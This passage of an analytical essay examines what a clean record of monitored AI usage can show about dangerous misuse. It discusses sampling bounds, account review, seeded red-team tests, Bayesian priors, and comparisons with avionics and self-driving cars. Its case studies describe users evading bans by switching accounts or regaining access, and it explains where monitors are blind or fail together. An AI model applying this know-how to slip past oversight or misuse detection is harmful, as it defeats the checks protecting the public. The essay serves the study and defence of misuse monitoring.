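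Anthropic later reported that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run a larger campaign, which produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The campaign used two main groups of accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the other.

A random sample would easily have included conversations from a campaign of that size. If each exchange counts as a conversation and the service handles 100 million a day, the campaign made up about 1.6% of three months' traffic, so a random sample of a million would contain about 16,000 of its exchanges. But a reviewer who read them one at a time might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic says that in the earlier campaigns, a typical prompt could seem harmless until tens of thousands of similar ones arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

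The third case involves biology and is harder to judge. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could lead to better vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Although the classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated further because of the content and a link to a military institute.

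The investigation led to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and told the authorities and other affected AI companies, but it didn't publish the number of accounts. The operator regained access within days. It isn't clear how long the service had been running before the ban.

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. Even a full investigation did not give a simple yes or no on whether such cases belong in a count of dangerous uses, and a classifier that reads one conversation can hardly do better.

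In the fourth case, OpenAI had found the user before anyone was hurt. In June 2025, its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to a Canadian minister that human reviewers had examined the account and the company had banned it. OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules.

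The perpetrator also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after their name became public. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the perpetrator created it after the ban and kept talking to ChatGPT. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a police spokesman confirming that OpenAI contacted investigators after the shooting.

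So at least two accounts were involved, and the second went undetected for up to eight months. The detector worked on the first account as a way of enforcing OpenAI's rules, but the process as a whole did not warn the police, so whether that account counts as a detection depends on which outcome is being measured. Anyone reporting a sensitivity figure should therefore specify whether it measures flags, bans or referrals.

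### Why these reports give no rate

Threat reports rarely give the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Even with it, a reader would need to know what share of the true cases the investigators would have recognised, which nobody knows.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If the bans were correct, at least 832 accounts broke its rules on cyber misuse. But this doesn't put an upper limit on how many did, and the count could double because misuse doubled or because Anthropic hired more investigators. Dividing the count by the total number of Claude accounts would give the share that Anthropic caught, which could be much smaller than the share that misused the model.

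A systematic search comes closer to a rate because it has a defined period and target. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had harmful uses. But Anthropic doesn't say how much activity the search covered, and the search could include only people Anthropic had already connected with those institutions.

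Another difficulty is deciding what to count. In a Russian case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group that was developing software for armed drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The case could count as one dangerous group, one dangerous account or nine accounts with dangerous owners. A conversation picked at random from the group would quite possibly have had nothing to do with the drone software.

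Investigations can find campaigns that a usage sample would probably miss. Suppose a group holds 100 dangerous conversations in a week, on a service that handles 700 million. A random sample of one million contains one conversation in 700, so the chance that it includes at least one of the group's is

1 − (1 − 1/700)^100 ≈ 13%

There is thus an 87% chance that the sample contains none of the campaign's conversations, in which case even a perfect detector would miss it. If the detector recognises only one in ten of the group's conversations, the chance of finding the campaign falls from 13% to 1.4%. A campaign would need about 2,100 conversations in that week to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample.

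An investigator who recognises one of the 100 conversations may find the other 99 by following the account. This makes investigations good at finding cases, but their results are hard to convert into a rate because the investigator did not choose those 99 at random.

### What account review can establish

One of the most direct ways companies look for users who hide their purpose is to judge the whole account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when automated systems flag an account, trained staff look at the surrounding conversations and the user's earlier behaviour. The company notes that the automated systems may not fully capture intent.

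A campaign can be likely to trigger a flag even when each of its conversations is unlikely to. If each of 100 conversations has an independent 2% chance of triggering a flag, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A reviewer who then opens the account can read all 100 together.

Account review helps only if the detector has some chance of flagging the user. If the chance is zero for each conversation, it is still zero after 100 of them. The company also has to recognise accounts that belong to the same person, which OpenAI failed to do in the Tumbler Ridge case, and it needs records to review. Account review can therefore show that a particular user is dangerous and raise the sensitivity for people who leave small clues, but it can't bound the number who leave none.

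### Seeded tests

A company can measure part of its sensitivity to concealed cases by planting some. In a *seeded test*, staff or outside experts add realistic dangerous conversations to the traffic without telling the reviewers, then count how many the reviewers catch. This tests the whole process, including whether the monitoring is switched on. A few such conversations on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors worked would probably have revealed that the biology filters weren't running there.

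Seeded tests also avoid some of the privacy problems of reading real users' conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes detectors for psychologically harmful chatbot answers, recommends checking a detector on synthetic conversations and outside datasets before release, so that staff don't have to read production traffic routinely.

The people who write the test cases should be at least as capable as the users of concern. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes giving a red team a set of harmful requests and at least the resources a novice would have. The developer then measures how many requests each member gets the model to fulfil and how much time they spend getting past the safeguards.

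*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team does. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

Suppose a red team writes 20 disguised conversations and the monitoring system catches 12. The observed sensitivity is 60%, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is 39%. With a sensitivity of 39%, a clean sample of a million conversations would bound dangerous use at about 7.6 per million, even if every dangerous user concealed their purpose. (Allowing for a 5% risk of error across both figures would raise the bound somewhat.)

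This is the kind of outside figure that partial identification requires, but it depends on the assumption that real users are no better at concealment than the red team. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) warn in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that results on constructed cases probably overstate real safety, because real adversaries can be more creative. A poor result is easier to interpret, because if the red team gets 15 of its 20 conversations past the monitors, the company knows that people of similar skill could do so too.

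Even a reliable measure of how hard a model is to misuse doesn't show how many people will try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that researchers still need better ways to relate red-team results to overall risk.

### Outside tips and shared intelligence

Outside tips come from police, victims, journalists and anyone else who learns of a case without using the company's detectors. They are especially valuable because they can reveal users the detectors would never have found. For example, OpenAI discovered the second Tumbler Ridge account through a name in the news.

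Cases found by police investigation would allow a rough test of the sensitivity of a company's flagging. If the police found ten people who had used a model to plan violence, and the company had already flagged four of them, its sensitivity for that group would be about 40%. In capture-recapture terms, the police provide the second list. That list is probably more independent of the company's flags than one produced by a second language model, because the police can find people through physical evidence, witnesses or purchases.

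The police list also has gaps. It includes people who attracted attention or did harm, but leaves out those who got help and have not yet used it. For the most destructive uses there may be no police cases at all, and a company can't wait for an attack to find out whether its detector works. A lack of tips is weak evidence that the detector missed no one, although a tip can prove that it missed someone.

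Companies can also share what they find, which can reveal a project that someone has spread over several services when no single company would see enough to recognise it. Anthropic used reports from industry partners to help identify who was responsible for the distillation campaigns of early 2026, and it now shares technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing cannot reveal what someone does with a model they run privately.

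Sharing also makes it harder to estimate how many cases remain hidden. Suppose the lists of 40 and 50 accounts in the capture-recapture example belong to two companies that serve the same users, and the first gives its list to the second. The second company now has 70 accounts, including all 40 of the first company's. The formula then gives 40 × 70 / 40 = 70, down from 100. Since 70 accounts have already been found, this estimate wrongly implies that none remain hidden.

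## How much weight a clean record can carry

A clean record is a body of monitored usage in which nobody confirmed a dangerous use. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how many cases the monitoring would have found if the danger were real. Suppose a company checks a million conversations with a process that recognises half of all dangerous ones, and finds none. If someone had thought it equally likely that one conversation in ten million was dangerous or that none were, they should lower the probability of danger only from 50% to 49%. If the suspected rate had been one in 100,000, the probability should fall to under 1%.

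### Comparing two explanations

The rule of three gives the highest rate compatible with a clean sample, but not the probability that any particular rate is true. To get that, you have to compare explanations. With n conversations, a sensitivity of Se and a prevalence of p, the company should confirm n × Se × p cases on average. The probability that it confirms none is about

e^(−n × Se × p)

If nobody uses the model dangerously, and reviewers dismiss every false alarm, the probability of a clean record is one. If dangerous use occurs at a rate of one in ten million, the company would expect 0.05 confirmed cases, so it would still have a 95% chance of a clean record. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of dangerous use at that rate, compared with none, by the ratio of these two probabilities. Odds of 1 to 1 become 0.95 to 1, so the probability of dangerous use at that rate falls from 50%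 to 49%.

The table gives the results for other rates, again for a million conversations and 50% sensitivity.

| Suspected rate (conversations) | Cases a day | Confirmed cases expected | Chance of a clean record at this rate | Probability of this rate afterwards, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 49.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.05 | 95% | 49% |
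| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A clean record is informative only about rates at which the company should have found several cases. Finding none when three were expected divides the odds of that rate by 20, while finding none when half a case was expected divides them by 1.6. To divide the odds of a one-in-ten-million rate by 20, the company would have to check 60 million conversations.

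Companies have documented plenty of serious misuse, for instance in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), so a record can be clean only for a narrower category of misuse. But one would expect to see a narrower category less often, so a clean record for it is less informative.

### The choice of prior

Comparing one suspected rate with zero is artificial, because the true rate could be any value. A full Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible rate before anyone looks at the data.

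Suppose a perfect detector finds nothing in a million conversations. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the 95% upper bound is three per million, the same bound the rule of three gives. If it treats every order of magnitude between one in 1,000 and one in a billion as equally likely, the bound is 0.8 per million. Extending that range down to one in a trillion lowers the bound to 0.4 per million, and extending it further would lower the bound again, even though the data are the same each time.

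*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that conclusions depend heavily on such assumptions when there are few or no failures. One remedy is *conservative Bayesian inference*, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also applies to self-driving cars. The analyst states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior that fits it.

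For example, suppose a company is 80% confident that at most one conversation in ten million is dangerous, and wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The most pessimistic prior puts an 80% probability on exactly one in ten million and 20% on just over one in a million. With a perfect detector, a clean sample of 1.7 million conversations is enough, compared with three million under the rule of three. If the company starts only 50% confident, it needs 3.3 million.

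*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly argues that high prior confidence in a car's safety could reduce the required test driving to a feasible distance. But that confidence has to come from other evidence, and it has to concern a stricter limit than the one the company wants to prove. If the company wants to prove that the rate is below one in a million, and is 80% confident only of that, the most pessimistic prior puts all the probability close to that limit. Clean data can't distinguish a rate just below the limit from one just above it, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 80% however much data the company collects.

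### A detector that might be blind

These calculations treat the detector's sensitivity as known. But there may be a small chance that the detector can't recognise the dangerous use at all, perhaps because the requests take a form nobody thought of. Such a detector would always produce a clean record, so a clean record can't be evidence against this possibility.

Let π be the prior probability that the dangerous use occurs, and β the probability that the detector is blind to it. As the clean record grows without limit, the company's confidence that the use does not occur approaches

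(1 − π) / (1 − π + πβ)

If π is 50%, the company can be at most 99% confident when β is 1%, 95% when β is 5%, and 83% when β is 20%.

Most of that confidence can come from a fairly small sample. Suppose the suspected rate is one in 100,000, and there is a 5% chance that the detector is blind and a 95% chance that it catches half of all cases. The first million clean conversations raise the company's confidence from 50% to 94.7%. Checking all the traffic the service will ever handle could raise it only to 95.2%. The probability that the detector is blind also rises, from 5% to almost 10%, because blindness is one possible reason for finding nothing.

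Anthropic had a blind spot of this kind on its contractor platforms, which had no biology filters to raise an alarm, whatever anyone typed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

Seeded tests are much better than more data for checking whether reviewers can recognize a high-consequence use. Catching even one planted conversation shows that reviewers aren't blind to conversations like it, which another billion clean conversations could not show.

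### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced a similar problem when computers began to control aircraft. For civil airliners, the most often quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to about this standard. They assumed that each input to a program has the same small chance of causing a failure. This is the same model as the rule of three, with inputs in place of conversations.

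A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight corresponds to one failure in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found that waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy of the software, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also found an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a program receives one input a month in service and engineers can test ten a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. An AI company can speed up tests of its model in the same way, but it can't speed up the arrival of real users, whose choices a usage record measures.

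Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer has no other information about it. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some number of hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running that many more without failure. If we count conversations instead of hours, a million conversations that a perfect detector finds clean give only a 1% chance that a full day's traffic of 100 million contains no dangerous use. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would need 1.9 billion clean conversations, or 19 days of traffic.

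Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very high confidence has to come mostly from prior beliefs. In one of their examples, engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000, so they essentially have to believe in the million hours before they start testing.

A record of past successes gives limited support for believing that the next product will also succeed. If n earlier products from the same process all met the standard, and nothing else is known about the process, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten models without a catastrophic misuse, the next model has a 92% chance of also having none. Littlewood and Strigini call the assumptions behind the formula probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones. This is a serious concern with language models, because developers usually release a new one to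 do things the old one couldn't.

### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars are a more recent comparison. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

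Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower. Waymo considers the distance too short for a statistical comparison of deaths and doesn't report them separately.

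The same miles are strong evidence about crashes that cause serious injury or death, because human drivers would have had many such crashes over that distance. At the human rate for the places where Waymo drives, there would have been about 58, and Waymo had about three.

Kalra and Paddock also note that developers could not drive enough miles before selling the cars. A usage record has the same limitation because it can grow only after people have access to the model.

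### What carries over to language models

The same statistics apply directly to language model conversations, and an AI company has far more data. A service with 100 million conversations a day handles 275 million in less than three days. But a dangerous conversation is much harder to detect than a fatal crash, because it can look like an ordinary one.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts can check a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. Later recordings generally show whether letting the car continue was a mistake, but when the monitor intervenes, analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. An AI company can rarely use either method, because it doesn't see what users do with the model's answers, or what they would have done if the model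 hadn't refused.

Salako and Muhammad also found that failure counts that aren't broken down by type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. A report of "no confirmed misuse" has even less detail, because a reader can't tell whether nobody attempted misuse, the detector missed the attempts, or reviewers dismissed them.

Misuse also differs from road hazards because some users actively look for the model's weaknesses, whereas bad weather is no more likely at the junctions where a car performs worst. So the rate of successful misuse could be close to zero for a year and then jump in a day. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes a constant failure probability, and they note that a changing one would require even more testing.

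A clean record can lose much of its value when the context changes, even if nobody is trying to defeat the system. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car moves to a setting where difficult situations are rarer, yet 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting count for only about 120 in the new one. The exact ratio depends on the example's assumptions, but a clean record would probably lose at least as much value when carried over from an old model to a more capable one, or from contractors to the public.

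The harm from misuse varies enormously. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 dangerous conversations do one unit of harm each, and the remaining one does a million units. The average is then about 101 units, and 99% of the harm comes from the rare kind. A company that investigated 100 dangerous conversations would have a 99% chance of seeing none of that kind. If it saw none, it would estimate the average harm at one unit, about 100 times too low.

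Common, milder misuse is a poor stand-in for the worst cases. People who write scam messages have little in common with people who try to make biological weapons, so we can infer almost nothing about the number of weapons projects from a low rate of scams. On the road, by contrast, serious injuries and deaths come from the same sorts of crash, so a large fall in injuries is reasonable evidence that deaths will fall too.

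### Safety cases and risk reports

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a hypothetical developer argues that the expected harm from its AI assistant stays below a threshold. None of the claims in the outline of this argument relies on a low count of dangerous requests.

The developer puts the red team's results into an "uplift model", which combines a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work with an estimate of how long novices would keep working. If safeguards make an attack take longer, more people give up. The developer then compares the risk with and without the assistant.

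In this safety case, classifiers block requests, repeated suspicious requests lead to bans, and the jailbreaks that the classifiers catch become training data for updates every 24 hours. If the estimated risk starts to rise towards the threshold, the developer has to correct it within a set time, which is one month in the example. This requires monitoring that detects changes quickly, which is different from having a long clean record.

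*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, uses monitoring in much the same way. A developer can argue either that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that safeguards control the ones it has. Monitoring is one of these safeguards, meant to detect attempts at misuse and stop them before they cause severe harm. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report likewise has an appendix on "security, monitoring, and related safeguards".

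Anthropic's August 2026 report cites usage data as evidence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought the missing filters were very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the contractors' conversations were short. This argument is sensible if a weapons project needs sustained help, though someone could split a project into many short conversations.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much such evidence contributes to the overall rating. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report presents its analysis of chemical and biological weapons less formally than its analysis of misaligned models.

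A few incidents can affect a rating more than a long period without any. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This estimate concerns the behaviour of models rather than users, but the statistical reasoning is similar. A single confirmed case disproves the claim that something never happens, which a clean record can only make somewhat more likely.

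Outside review can catch when a company has treated missing information as good news. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covered automated AI research, a separate subject from misuse. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. From the original report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, although later evidence suggested that the model couldn't do research in key domains. A company makes a similar mistake if it counts conversations as harmless when its detector couldn't assess them.

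### Combining a clean record with other evidence

The best argument for relying on a clean record is one that uses it as part of a larger case and counts projects instead of conversations. Suppose a biological weapons project takes 200 conversations, and each has an independent 2% chance of leading reviewers to the account. If the company scans all its traffic, it will catch 98% of these projects. If it then finds none in a year, the upper bound is about three projects a year, and no random sample of practical size could establish a bound that low.

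Other evidence can lower the estimated risk further. If tests of the safeguards show that at most one project in 100 would get the help it needed, then out of three projects a year, at most 0.03 would succeed in getting it, or about one every 33 years. Capability tests may show that even those users would gain little they couldn't find elsewhere. Outside tips provide a check on the monitoring, and one in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover another failure on its contractor platforms.

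This argument is strong if the protections fail independently, but the same people may defeat all of them. Someone with enough expertise to avoid every flag is also more likely than others to get past the safeguards and to have the skill to use the answers.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with backup software. Programs written by separate teams fail together more often than engineers had hoped, because some inputs are hard for every team. If monitoring misses 10% of projects and safeguards fail to stop 10%, then 1% get through both when the failures are independent, but 10% do when both measures fail on the same projects. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining a clean test record with a good development history raises confidence only modestly.

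The seriousness of this objection depends on who the safety case covers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* covers only novices, whom it defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Novices are probably worse at hiding a project, so a clean record from a well-tested full scan is fairly good evidence that few of them are trying. The same record is very weak evidence about experts and states, so a safety case about them has to rest almost entirely on what the model can do and how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

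A company can partly measure how often its protections fail together by having skilled red teams attempt whole projects while the monitoring is running, then counting how many attempts both get the help they need and escape notice. If none of 30 independent attempts did both, the joint failure rate for people of similar skill could still be as high as about 10%.
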